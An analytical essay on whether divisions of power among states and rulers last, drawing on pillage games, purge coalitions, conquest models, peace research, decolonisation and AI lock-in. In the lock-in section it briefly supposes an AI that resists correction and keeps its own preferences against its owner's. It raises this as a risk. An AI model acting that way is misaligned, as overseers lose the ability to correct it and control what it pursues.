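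The stable set also includes some unequal divisions. For three holders, Kerber and Rowat (2011), in *A Ramsey Bound on Stable Sets in Jordan Pillage Games*, report that the set contains exactly nine divisions. In three of them, one holder has everything, and in another three, two holders have half each. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, give the remaining three, in which one holder has half and the others have a quarter each. For any number of holders, each must have either nothing or the total divided by a power of two.

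None of these divisions can overturn another, because the people who would gain from the change are never richer, as a group, than those who would lose. Anyone who gains must at least double their wealth, so the gainers' total gain is at least as large as their original wealth. That gain equals the losers' total loss, which can't exceed what the losers originally had.

This weakens the precedent objection. Foresight would stop 51 of Davidson's 100 people from excluding the other 49, because 51 isn't a power of two and their group would therefore split again. But 64 people could exclude the other 36, then divide everything equally and be safe from one another.

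The result also depends on the next victim knowing in advance that it will be robbed. If three holders rob the fourth and each of the three is equally likely to be robbed next, each has a two-thirds chance of ending up with 50. That is worth 33 on average, compared with the 25 each has now. A holder willing to gamble would join in, as Davidson's first reply suggests. In Jordan's theory nobody gambles like this, because everyone has the same expectation about what would happen next.

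Even a small inequality can make a division unstable. If four holders have 26, 25, 25 and 24, the richest can take everything from the poorest while the other two stand aside, since they lose nothing and the resulting 50–25–25 division is stable. Real governments might be more alarmed by a neighbour that had nearly doubled its wealth.

### When robbery is costly or defence is strong

More divisions last if robbery destroys some of the wealth. When three holders have equal shares, any two of them already have two-thirds of it, so they gain by robbing the third only if the robbery destroys less than a third of the total.

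Stronger defence can also make a safe division unsafe. Suppose attackers need two and a half times their victim's wealth to win. Three equal holders are then safe, because any two have only twice the wealth of the third. But this makes four equal holders unsafe, because three can rob the fourth without fearing that one of them will be next. The table shows which equal divisions last at different strengths of defence if everyone looks ahead.

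| Attackers need more than | 2 holders | 3 holders | 4 holders | 5 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times the victims' wealth | Lasts | Fails | Lasts | Fails |
| 2.5 times | Lasts | Lasts | Fails | Lasts |
| 3.5 times | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts | Fails |
| 5 times | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts |

Defence therefore protects everyone only if each party can hold off all the others at once. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike may make this possible. A moderate defensive advantage, such as better air defences, might only make the winners of the first robbery feel secure.

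Which divisions are stable also depends on how wealth turns into power. Rowat and Kerber consider a case in which power rises with the square root of wealth, so each extra unit of wealth adds less power. Two small holders together then match a large one who is four times as rich as each of them, so the stable division changes from 50–25–25 to one in which the largest holder has two thirds and the others have a sixth each. In another case, a coalition is only as strong as its richest member, so allies gain nothing by joining forces and any equal division is safe.

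Some sources of power, such as an arsenal or a mountain range, don't depend on wealth. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) give each of three holders a fixed strength in addition to its wealth. If these strengths are large enough that two holders with nothing could still rob a third who owned everything, the only stable divisions are those in which two holders have half each and the third has nothing. But if the excluded holder's fixed strength exceeds another holder's by more than half the total wealth, the excluded holder can take the other's place, and no stable set of divisions exists.

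They found that stable sets often fail to exist when the holders have unequal strength, and that divisions leaving all three holders with something are stable only in special cases. This makes a permanent balance among three unequal AI powers look less likely. But even without a stable set, a division may not collapse soon, because robbery in these games always succeeds and uses up no resources, while war can fail and consumes resources.

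A lasting division can also be wasteful. *Pillage and property* considers only transfers of existing wealth, whereas *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* considers transfers that would raise output. Land reform might increase the harvest, for example, but landowners block it because giving up their land might leave them too weak to insist on compensation. A country with idle chips might likewise refuse to transfer them to one that could use them better.

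### Coalitions that fear the next purge

In Jordan's game, the robbers' loot makes them stronger. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies ruling groups whose members can remove one another, but a removed member's power disappears instead of passing to the others. A coalition needs more than half the power of the current group to remove the rest. The survivors can then remove one another in the same way, so people join a purge only if they expect to survive the next one.

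Among three politicians with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to help remove the third, and all three stay.

If a fourth politician joins with a power of 10, the first three, who have 12 between them, can remove him knowing that they will be safe from one another afterwards. He can't save himself by offering an alliance to one or two of them, because they couldn't trust him not to use his greater power to remove them later. He would do better if he could permanently reduce his power to 4.5. The group with powers of 3, 4 and 4.5 could then safely remove the politician with 5, and would prefer to, because each member would have a larger share of power than in a group that included him.

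A leader in AI could face a coalition of this kind if it was stronger than each of its rivals but weaker than all of them together. It might then gain from giving up some power, for instance by letting others run part of its computing. But it would have to do so irreversibly, and AI software is easy to copy back.

If all members have almost the same power, the groups that last have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members instead of Jordan's 1, 2, 4 or 8. A pair can't last because one of the two is always slightly stronger, whereas in Jordan's game two robbers can divide the loot so that they end up exactly equal in power. The difference depends on whether attackers can share out what they capture. Two of three great powers might attack the third and end up equally powerful if they can use its machines at once, but if the third power disables the machines first, the weaker attacker has more reason to fear its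 ally.

People don't always foresee the next purge. After Lenin's death in 1924, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin push Leon Trotsky aside. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin against them, and by 1929 he had turned on Bukharin too. He later had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin executed, and one of his agents killed Trotsky.

### When repeated conquest ends in one empire

In the model of conquest by Dziubiński and colleagues, kingdoms fight their neighbours, and the winner takes the loser's territory and resources, which improves its odds in the next war. Rulers who expect to win that war too have little reason to hold back. In the model, many small kingdoms fight constantly, and the eventual winner grows slowly and uncertainly at first, then very fast.

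Hirshleifer's contest formula, with total resources in place of fighting effort, shows how war changes a division of resources. The result depends on decisiveness, m, which measures how strongly an advantage in resources improves a side's chance of winning. When m is 1, each side ends up on average with what it had. When m is above 1, the richer side gains on average, which favours ever larger empires. When m is below 1, the poorer side gains on average, so small kingdoms have a reason to challenge big ones. If two kingdoms start with 60 and 40 units of resources, the richer expects to end up with 69 when m is 2 and 55 when m is 0.5.

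Suppose ten kingdoms start with equal resources, m is 2, and one of them fights the other nine in turn. Its chance of winning is 50% for the first war, 80% for the second and 90% for the third, if it wins each war before. Its chance of winning all nine is about 30%, but once it has won the first two, its chance of winning the remaining seven is 76%. Rivals who want to stop a future hegemon should therefore act early, when they are least sure who it will be.

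Dziubiński and colleagues compare their results with the rise of China's first empire. The state of Qin grew over many generations, then conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Conquest didn't remove the dangers inside the empire, and the dynasty fell only about fifteen years later. After the first emperor died in 210 BC, courtiers forged an order to replace his chosen heir, and revolts soon broke out across the country.

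Geography can stop conquest before one ruler has everything. In the model, an empire can expand only into neighbouring countries, so it stops growing when it has no neighbours left. Long-range drones and robot ships could make distant countries into neighbours, but nuclear weapons could make the last few conquests far too destructive to be worthwhile.

Outsiders can also keep the competition going. In *Conflict Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica found that conflict tends to produce a hegemon when outsiders have little influence. In a simple example, these hegemons have high taxes, well-paid officials and poor citizens. A hegemon that ruled the whole world would face no outsiders. But competition doesn't guarantee good results. In *Survival of the weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) note that India had competing societies but relatively little innovation.

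### How long peace lasts after war

Bargaining theory implies that a peace settlement lasts while each side has roughly what it could win by fighting. In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), the political scientist Suzanne Werner found evidence that peace is more likely to fail when relative power changes after the war. The side that has become stronger then has a reason to demand new terms.

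Werner and Amy Yuen found in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that ceasefires made under outside pressure were more likely to fail. If one side wins most of the battles, both learn what further fighting would bring and can agree on terms that reflect this. If the advantage keeps shifting, or outsiders stop the war early, the two sides may still disagree about who would have won. In 1956, American pressure made Israel, Britain and France withdraw from Egypt, and Israel and Egypt were at war again eleven years later.

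Virginia Page Fortna argued that good agreements also help. Her *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examined ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997 and found that peace lasted longer with demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions to settle disputes. After accounting for how the war had gone, Werner and Yuen doubted that strong agreements made much difference. This is hard to settle from the records because governments may put the most effort into agreements where they expect the most trouble, which would make the agreements look less useful than they are.

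Korea shows that a settlement can survive a huge change in relative economic power. The 1953 armistice left two countries of roughly equal military strength on either side of a demilitarised zone. South Korea's economy is now dozens of times larger than North Korea's, but neither country has started another full-scale war. North Korean artillery within range of Seoul, American forces in the South and later North Korea's nuclear weapons meant that either side would risk very heavy losses by starting one.

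These studies cover ordinary changes in power, though. If two equal countries divide their gains equally, and one then doubles its resources every month while the other takes two months, the first will have 64 times as much as the second after a year. A settlement that matched their power when they signed it would be far out of date before most peacekeeping missions could assemble their troops. It would last only if the weaker country could still do enough damage to deter an attack, or if the terms changed automatically as power shifted.

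### How Europe lost its empires

Europe's empires are the largest recent example of countries losing what they had conquered. In 1945 Britain ruled about 700 million people outside the United Kingdom. By 1965 it ruled about 5 million, mostly in Hong Kong. France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal had lost most of their colonies by 1975.

Most of these empires ended without the colonies becoming stronger than the countries that ruled them. France had more than 400,000 troops in Algeria and had the military advantage by 1960, but it granted independence in 1962. Colonies had become harder to hold because two world wars had weakened European governments, colonised people had organised against them, and both the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the old empires.

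The table gives some of the reasons colonial rule ended and whether loyal AI would remove them.

| Why colonial rule became harder | Example | Would loyal AI and robots solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Local people resisted | The Algerian war of 1954–1962 | Perhaps, if robots did both the policing and the work |
| Soldiers turned against their government | Portuguese officers tired of colonial wars overthrew the regime in 1974 | Yes, if the machines stayed loyal |
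| Voters at home disliked the cost | French conscripts died in Algeria | Partly, by sparing conscripts and saving money |
| A stronger country objected | American pressure helped end Dutch rule in Indonesia in 1949 | No |

Several of the pressures that ended colonial rule came from the empires' need for people, so decolonisation is weak evidence that a future AI empire would fall apart. But a country that depended on another for trade or protection could still face the kind of pressure that the Netherlands did.

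The independence of former colonies may also depend on the balance of power. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Leo Blanken's Rational Empires* describes Blanken's view that the order after the Cold War may have been a fragile equilibrium. He suggested that imperial behaviour could gradually return if American dominance ended.

Foreign ownership of resources sometimes outlasted colonial rule. Congo became independent from Belgium in 1960, but the Belgian company Union Minière kept running copper mines there until the Congolese government took them over at the start of 1967.

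### Could AI stop the usual causes of change?

Even a ruler with no foreign rivals can lose power. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, divide the threats to non-democratic rulers into internal ones, such as palace coups and the collapse of a supporting coalition, and external ones, such as mass protests and revolutions. Rulers often respond by putting loyal people in jobs that need competent ones. A ruler whose AI was both loyal and competent wouldn't have to give up competence to get loyalty.

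In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make an argument about whole institutions similar to Christiano's about AI managers. An AI system's goals are stored as data, so an institution could keep many copies and check them against one another. It could test new systems against the old ones before giving them power, and replace any whose goals had changed. They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps much longer, if most of the world's economic and military power backed it.

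Copying data protects well against random errors. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a given period, three or more will be corrupted in the same period only about once in 100,000 periods. Otherwise, the institution can restore any damaged copies from the good ones.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives more reasons why a division might last. Rulers might live indefinitely, and once technology had advanced nearly as far as it could, few new inventions would be left to upset the existing order.

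AI could preserve a fair division in the same way. If several countries jointly controlled the AI systems that enforced a treaty, and none could reprogram them alone, a promise to share later would be much easier to believe. Davidson has this in mind when he suggests that AI might allow binding promises. Such systems could also keep enforcing a bad treaty after everyone regretted it.

A regime would need an extremely low risk of failure to last millions of years. With a 1% chance of falling each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If four causes contribute equally to that risk and AI removes three of them, the yearly risk falls to 0.25%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is still only 8%. The regime would need a yearly risk below one in a million to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years.

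Many risks would also affect every copy at once. If all five AI systems had the same hidden flaw, they would agree with one another and all be wrong. An attacker who found a way into one could probably get into the others. Using different designs would help, but the systems might then interpret the same goal differently, and the institution would need someone to settle their disagreements.

Loyal AI also doesn't remove every human conflict. If a ruler dies, the AI has to obey someone else, and the candidates have good reason to fight over the succession. Two rulers with perfectly loyal AI can still go to war. That is why Finnveden and his co-authors give their institution most of the world's economic and military power from the start. They show how a dominant group might stay dominant, but not that any division among rivals would last.

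A ruler might not want to lock anything in. Some people expect that a ruler who no longer feared rivals, and had honest AI advisers, would become more generous and keep revising his views. No ruler has ever had this kind of security, so history offers little evidence either way. Such a ruler could also become crueller, and citizens without any power of their own would have to accept whatever he chose. If the AI resisted correction and its goals differed from its owner's, it might preserve its own preferences instead.

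### Would sharing powerful AI more widely be stable?

Some AI safety writers think that giving many people very capable AI would be even less stable than leaving such power with one ruler. They argue that AI could design new weapons and better AI, so a balance that held one year might fail the next because one person had invented something the others couldn't stop. Anyone who expected to fall behind would also have a reason to attack first.

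If a single attack can cause a catastrophe, the risk rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack in a given year. With two people, the chance that at least one tries is 0.2%. With 100 it is nearly 10%, and with 10,000 an attempt is almost certain. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a future invention of any kind let small groups cause mass destruction, preventing that might require extensive surveillance and much stronger global government.

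Surveillance would bring back the problem that wide access was meant to solve, because whoever ran the system could see everyone's plans and decide which machines they could use. Leaving the most powerful AI with one group to restrain everyone else has the same drawback, since that group could also use it to attack them.

The argument depends on attacks being easier than defence. With AI at its present level, attempted attacks can fail, and thousands of holders can also look for flaws, share warnings and help one another recover. Wide access also makes it harder for a small group to seize a state. Wide access is least convincing as a long-term solution if one successful attack could kill most people, since defenders would then have to stop every attack. A country could share today's models widely and still restrict later ones that made such an attack possible, provided it could recognise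 them in time.

Surveillance might be less dangerous if several governments had to approve every search, and if AI inspectors answered only narrow questions, such as whether a factory was making a banned weapon. No government could then use the system alone. But these governments would need enough independent power to stop a majority from excluding the rest, and enough foresight to refuse an invitation to join that majority.
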